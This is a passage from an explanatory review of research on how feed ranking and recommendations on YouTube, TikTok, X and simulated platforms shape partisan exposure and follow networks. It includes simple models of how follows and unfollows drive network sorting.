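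The fall in diversity was only about 0.6%, though, and few shoppers could have noticed it. The two groups also selected themselves. People with settled tastes may be more likely to click on recommendations, and their recommendations would then grow more focused even without a loop. Randomly switching off personalization for some users would have separated these explanations.

Ge and colleagues also note that an earlier study of film recommendations found the opposite: people who took the recommendations lost less diversity than those who did not. They suggest this is because a film site can fill its lists with niche titles that advertising neglects. The same kind of loop therefore produced different results with different catalogues. Neither study measured opposing views, and having less variety matters more for news than for shoes.

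### Experiments on YouTube

Researchers have studied opposing views more directly on YouTube, where recommendations lead people to many channels they have never subscribed to. A 2024 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts they called counterfactual bots. The bots first replayed the viewing histories of real users. Some then continued to watch what the real user had watched, while others used fixed rules to pick videos from YouTube's recommendations. Comparing the two groups let the researchers estimate the effect of the recommendation software separately from the user's own preferences.

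On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had chosen for themselves. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, regardless of what the bots had watched before. Recommendations on the home page adjusted more slowly.

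The redrawn network of people and posts predicts a similar pattern. Take a person who gets only 5% of their posts from the other group, on a platform where everyone else gets 20%. The first of the three random steps crosses with probability 0.05, and the other two together with probability 0.32. The person's recommendations then come from the other group with probability 0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95 × 0.32, or about 0.34. The share rises from 0.20 to 0.39 for an average user and from 0.05 to 0.34 for this person, so the most one-sided user gains the most. This match doesn't prove that collaborative filtering caused the observed pattern. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline content, and the study covers only the system after those changes.

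Bots have no opinions to change, so studies that use them cannot show how slanted recommendations affect people. Naijia Liu and colleagues tested the effects on people in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, published in 2025. They built a video site that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and altered the recommendations so that some participants saw an ideologically balanced set and others a slanted one. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on participants' opinions about policy.

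This agrees with the Facebook experiments in the previous section, where shifting the balance of sources barely changed attitudes. But Liu and colleagues tested short-term exposure, and a loop needs time to build up. Their result is evidence against the idea that a few sessions in a one-sided feed will convert someone, and is weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure.

### Audits of TikTok

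TikTok is the hardest case for the network models because its main feed depends so little on whom a person follows. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 audits of the feed with automated accounts located in New York, Texas and Georgia. They trained the accounts on Democratic or Republican videos, then recorded the roughly 394,000 videos that the For You feed recommended.

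Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking the other party. It remained after the researchers controlled for how popular the videos and their creators were.

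The calculations with two equal groups cannot produce this result because they treat the groups symmetrically, so two people with equally one-sided histories should get equally one-sided feeds. The difference could arise if one side had more users or made more of the videos that keep people watching, or if the ranker treated the two sides differently. An audit from outside the company can't distinguish between these explanations. Automated accounts also respond to videos in a much simpler way than people do, so the percentages may not apply to real users, whose feeds depend on every video they skip, finish or share.

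## How the feed changes whom people follow

Feed ranking can change whom people follow, but only indirectly and after a delay. Someone who sees a post may follow its author, and someone who sees too many irritating posts from an account may unfollow it. This delayed effect is the best defence of premise 5 against the 2020 election experiments on Facebook, in which a chronological feed did not change the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts. Both feeds drew on the same friends, Pages and groups, so the comparison could not have detected whether years of ranked feeds had influenced which sources people chose.

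### From a post to a new network

The path from the feed to the network and back has four steps:

1. **Exposure.** A person sees posts, including some from accounts they do not follow, because somebody reshared them or the software recommended them.
2. **Choice.** The person follows some of these authors and unfollows some other accounts.
3. **New network.** The person's ties change, and so do the accounts that others can find through this person.
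4. **New exposure.** The new set of followed accounts supplies different posts, even in chronological order. On X, the list of followed accounts is also an input to the software that ranks the feed.

Models of network formation mostly describe steps 2 and 3. For example, the rewiring model of Asikainen and colleagues takes step 1 as given, since a fixed fraction of meetings are with friends of friends regardless of what anyone posts. Simulations of account recommenders include software in step 1, but most treat step 4 as automatic by assuming that people hear equally from everyone they are tied to.

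A small extension of the rewiring model covers all four steps. Suppose that there are two equal groups, that a person always follows the same number of accounts, and that a fraction f of these belong to the other group. Three quantities then matter:

- e is the odds that an unfamiliar account on the person's screen belongs to the other group.
- h is how many times as likely the person is to follow an own-group account, once they have seen it, as one from the other group.
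- d is how many times as quickly the person drops accounts from the other group.

New follows from the other group and the person's own group arrive in the ratio e to h, and the person loses accounts in the ratio fd to 1 − f. The mix stops changing when the two ratios are equal, which gives

f/(1 − f) = e/(hd).

With e = 1 and h = d = 2, the odds are 1/4 and f is 0.2, as for the person who follows eight accounts from their own group and two from the other. If the person's preferences stay the same but the software starts showing unfamiliar accounts from their own group twice as often as those from the other, e falls to 1/2 and f eventually falls to 0.11. If the software instead favours the other group two to one, f rises to 0.33.

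The network also affects e. If f is 0.2 and people discover accounts only through friends of friends, e is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. With h = d = 2, f then falls towards 0.11, which lowers e again, and the groups end up completely separate. This happens whenever hd is greater than 2. The tipping point is the same as in the rewiring model, except that unfollowing now counts towards it. Out-of-network posts could prevent the separation by showing people accounts they wouldn't find through friends.

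### Following after a reshare

Seeing posts was linked to following their authors before Twitter introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Weng, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Information Diffusion in the Evolution of Social Networks*, had a complete record of eleven months of follows and messages on Yahoo! Meme, a site similar to Twitter that closed in 2012. About 85% of new follows closed a triangle. About a fifth of new follows went to somebody whose message had reached the new follower through a reshare. Nearly all of these also closed a triangle, so they would have looked like triadic closure in a record of follows alone.

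To separate triadic closure from the effect of seeing someone's messages, Weng and colleagues looked for the mixture of strategies that made the observed follows most likely. In the best fit, people followed a random friend of a friend 71% of the time, someone whose messages they had seen 12% of the time, and anyone the remaining 17%. Triadic closure dominated while people followed fewer than about 75 accounts. After that, they relied more on what they had seen, and tended to choose authors whose messages had reached them most often.

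Antoniades and Dovrolis (2013), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics in social networks*, looked for the same process on Twitter. They monitored 4,746 active users for a week in September 2012 and found that 17% of their new followers had received a retweet of their posts within the day before following them. In a smaller dataset, people who had received such a retweet were at least 100 times as likely to follow the author as people equally close in the network who had not. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the retweet caused the follow. The association was much stronger if the author already followed the recipient, which suggests that some of the pairs knew each other. But the experimental result that amplifying somebody's posts closes triads on Twitter makes it more plausible that retweets cause follows.

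### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report the most direct test of the whole path. In summer 2023, without X's cooperation, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on one feed for about seven weeks. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. About 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The researchers compared each group that switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 of them followed.

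The effects below are in standard deviations. Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on all outcomes except partisanship and the liberal share, while none of the effects of switching it off was significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policies and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
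| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of followed accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Conservative activists' share of followed accounts | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Liberal share of followed accounts | −0.04 | −0.06 |

People who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

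A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth, and the share of liberal posts by 1.0 point. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. So the algorithm promoted conservative activists, and people newly exposed to it began following more of them.

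To isolate the effect of the new follows, Gauthier and colleagues then compared only chronological feeds, which the algorithm does not rank. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9.0 percentage points, or 60%. On these estimates, the delayed effect through follows was about three times the immediate effect of the ranking. A few new follows can have this much effect if the accounts post often.

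The estimate is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison includes only about 150 people. Feeds recorded before the experiment showed no such difference, so it is unlikely to come from chance in the original assignment.

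The researchers conclude that after people switch the algorithm off, they keep following the accounts it led them to, because seven weeks on the chronological feed had no significant effect on the follow lists of people who had been using the algorithmic one. However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The people who acquired new conservative follows were not the same people as those whose follows didn't change, and the researchers collected each list only once, after the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which is not the default, may also have reacted differently to the algorithm than other users. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference between the groups, but an unrecorded trait such as a desire for control might explain some of it.

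The lists are undated, so they also can't show which change came first. People may have followed conservative activists and then adopted their views, or changed their views and then looked for accounts that matched. This is again the problem of separating influence from selection, although random assignment establishes that the algorithm started the process.

These results confirm that a feed can change the network, but they only partly fit the filter bubble argument. Under premise 5, the software pushes people in the direction they already lean. On X, conservative posts made up a larger share of political posts with the algorithm than without it, both for Democrats (9.3% against 5.4%) and for Republicans and independents (54.2% against 52.4%). Following a new conservative account narrows the mix of accounts a conservative follows but broadens a liberal's. Posts from activists fit premise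 5 better, because in both groups the algorithm promoted activists from a person's own side more strongly.

The tilt towards the right may predate the experiment. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter's engagement-based feed was already showing right-leaning accounts more often than people's follows would predict in February 2023, and left-leaning accounts less often.

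### Sorting by unfollowing

A network can also sort itself with no software choosing posts or accounts. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, simulated 100 users with 400 follows among them, in which everyone starts with a random opinion between −1 and 1 and sees the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow. At each step, one user does the following:

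1. The user's opinion moves towards the average of the messages on screen that are close enough to it, and ignores the rest.
2. The user reshares one of these agreeable messages or posts their own opinion.
3. With some probability, the user picks a disagreeable message, unfollows the account that posted or reshared it, and follows another account instead.

Suppose a user's opinion is 0.2, only messages within 0.4 of it influence them, and the screen shows messages at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6. The first two average 0.4, so if the user moves halfway toward that average, their opinion becomes 0.3. The third message has no influence, but the user may unfollow its sender.

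With these settings, users usually ended up in two groups with no ties between them and similar opinions within each. Influence alone could divide opinions but did not change the network. Unfollowing alone took a very long time to separate the network, which happened far faster when the two were combined. When users tolerated a wide enough range of opinions, they all converged on a single view instead.

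The researchers tried three ways of choosing the replacement account: at random, from accounts whose reshared messages were on screen, or from a recommender that suggested people who had recently posted something the user agreed with. All three led to similar final groups. The recommender more than doubled the speed of separation, and choosing from reshares doubled the number of closed triangles. So in this model unfollowing causes the sorting, while triadic closure and recommendation affect how quickly it happens and how tightly knit the groups become. This fits the simulations by Cinus and colleagues, in which results depended far more on whom people unfollowed than on whom the software suggested.

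The formula above explains why the separation is complete. Users in the model never drop an account for an agreeable message, so d is effectively infinite and f must fall to zero whatever e and h are. Real networks keep some ties between opposing sides, so when Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with retweets about the 2010 US midterm elections, they had to stop the simulation once it was as segregated as the real network. The match in segregation therefore doesn't test the model. The proportion of closed triangles also matched at that point, which is better evidence for the model.

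There is less evidence on how often people unfollow accounts because of disagreement. In a sample of 16,317 active Twitter users from spring 2020, Sasahara and colleagues found that 18.5% were following fewer accounts over time. The share who unfollowed anyone is at least that high, since others may have dropped some accounts while adding more, but the figure doesn't indicate why they did so.

Ranking could affect unfollowing as well as following. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research suggesting that X's algorithm favours posts people disagree with because people reply to argue. Such a ranker shows a person more opposing views at first, but if some of those posts come from accounts the person follows, it also gives them more reasons to unfollow, which could narrow their network later. In the example with h = d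 = 2, doubling d would cut f from 0.2 to 0.11. Nobody has measured whether this happens on X.

### A platform of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used language models instead of simple rules. Each of 500 simulated users had a biography drawn from a survey of American voters, with details such as age, party, religion and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main version) determined what each user posted and reshared, and whom they followed.

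In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, users sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means 8% of ties were between groups. A tenth of the users received 75–80% of all follows. The researchers concluded that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms, through a loop in which people reshare partisan posts and so expose the people who wrote them to potential followers.

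However, the basic platform did have a simple recommender, which filled half of each ten-post timeline with posts from accounts the user did not follow and favoured those that other users had reshared often. A better test is the version that showed these posts in chronological order. There, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but sorting by party did not decrease. Neither version personalized the recommended posts, so the sorting must have come from the simulated users' own choices.

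The simulated users' choices may be more partisan than real people's. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) reports that when language models construct social networks, politics matters more than it does in real ones. Adding interests to the users' descriptions did not help, because the models gave Democrats and Republicans stereotypically different interests. A simulated user's h in the formula is therefore probably too high, which would exaggerate the sorting and could also make remedies look weaker than they are. When Larooij and Törnberg showed simulated users more posts from the opposing party, the network hardly changed, but less partisan people might have followed some of the people who posted them.

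Larooij and Törnberg found the same patterns with two other language models, though models trained on similar text may share a bias. They call their findings a starting point and acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against reality. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), however, describes a simulation of 13,835 users in which adding verified news to feeds raised engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of people. That supports using simulated users to predict whether engagement will rise or fall, but it is weaker evidence that they choose whom to follow as people do, which is where the political bias matters most.

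### Data that would tell the explanations apart

A single snapshot of the follow network reveals f, and f depends only on e/(hd). A cross-group share of 0.2 could come from users who avoid the other group on a neutral platform, or from open-minded users whose software rarely shows them that group. Separating these explanations requires measuring each quantity:

| Quantity | Records needed | Closest evidence so far |
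|---|---|---|
| e, the accounts people see | Every unfamiliar account shown, and why it appeared | Feeds recorded by Gauthier and colleagues |
| h, the accounts they then follow | Dated follows linked to the posts that prompted them, plus the accounts people saw and did not follow | Weng and colleagues' record of Yahoo! Meme |
| d, the accounts they drop | Dated unfollows linked to the posts that came before | Sasahara and colleagues' count of shrinking follow lists |

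Outsiders can seldom get such records. Twitter did not provide the dates of follows, so Antoniades and Dovrolis had to download each user's list of followers about every five minutes. Gauthier and colleagues had their participants' permission but took only one snapshot. Researchers who run a feed can get better records. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky whose operators can link the posts they showed each person to that person's later likes and reposts. It is still hard to tell which actions the feed prompted. The operators counted 8,637 likes within a minute of somebody opening the feed and 161,669 with no time limit.

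Dated records alone would not show whether the feed caused a follow, because a recommender picks authors it predicts a person will like, and the person might have found and followed some of them anyway. A platform could measure the feed's effect by withholding an author's posts from a random half of the people due to see them, then comparing how many in each half followed the author over the next few months.

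The two explanations also make different predictions about new users. Suppose a platform randomly gave some newcomers a chronological feed and others a ranked one, and recorded their follows for several years. If ranking only speeds up sorting, as the recommender does in Sasahara and colleagues' model, the chronological group's follows should eventually become just as one-sided. If ranking re-sorts people, the difference between the groups should remain. Ranking could even shift both parties' follows in the same direction, as it would if X's algorithm led liberals as well as conservatives to follow more conservative accounts. Moving some of the ranked group to the chronological feed after a year would show whether people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to.
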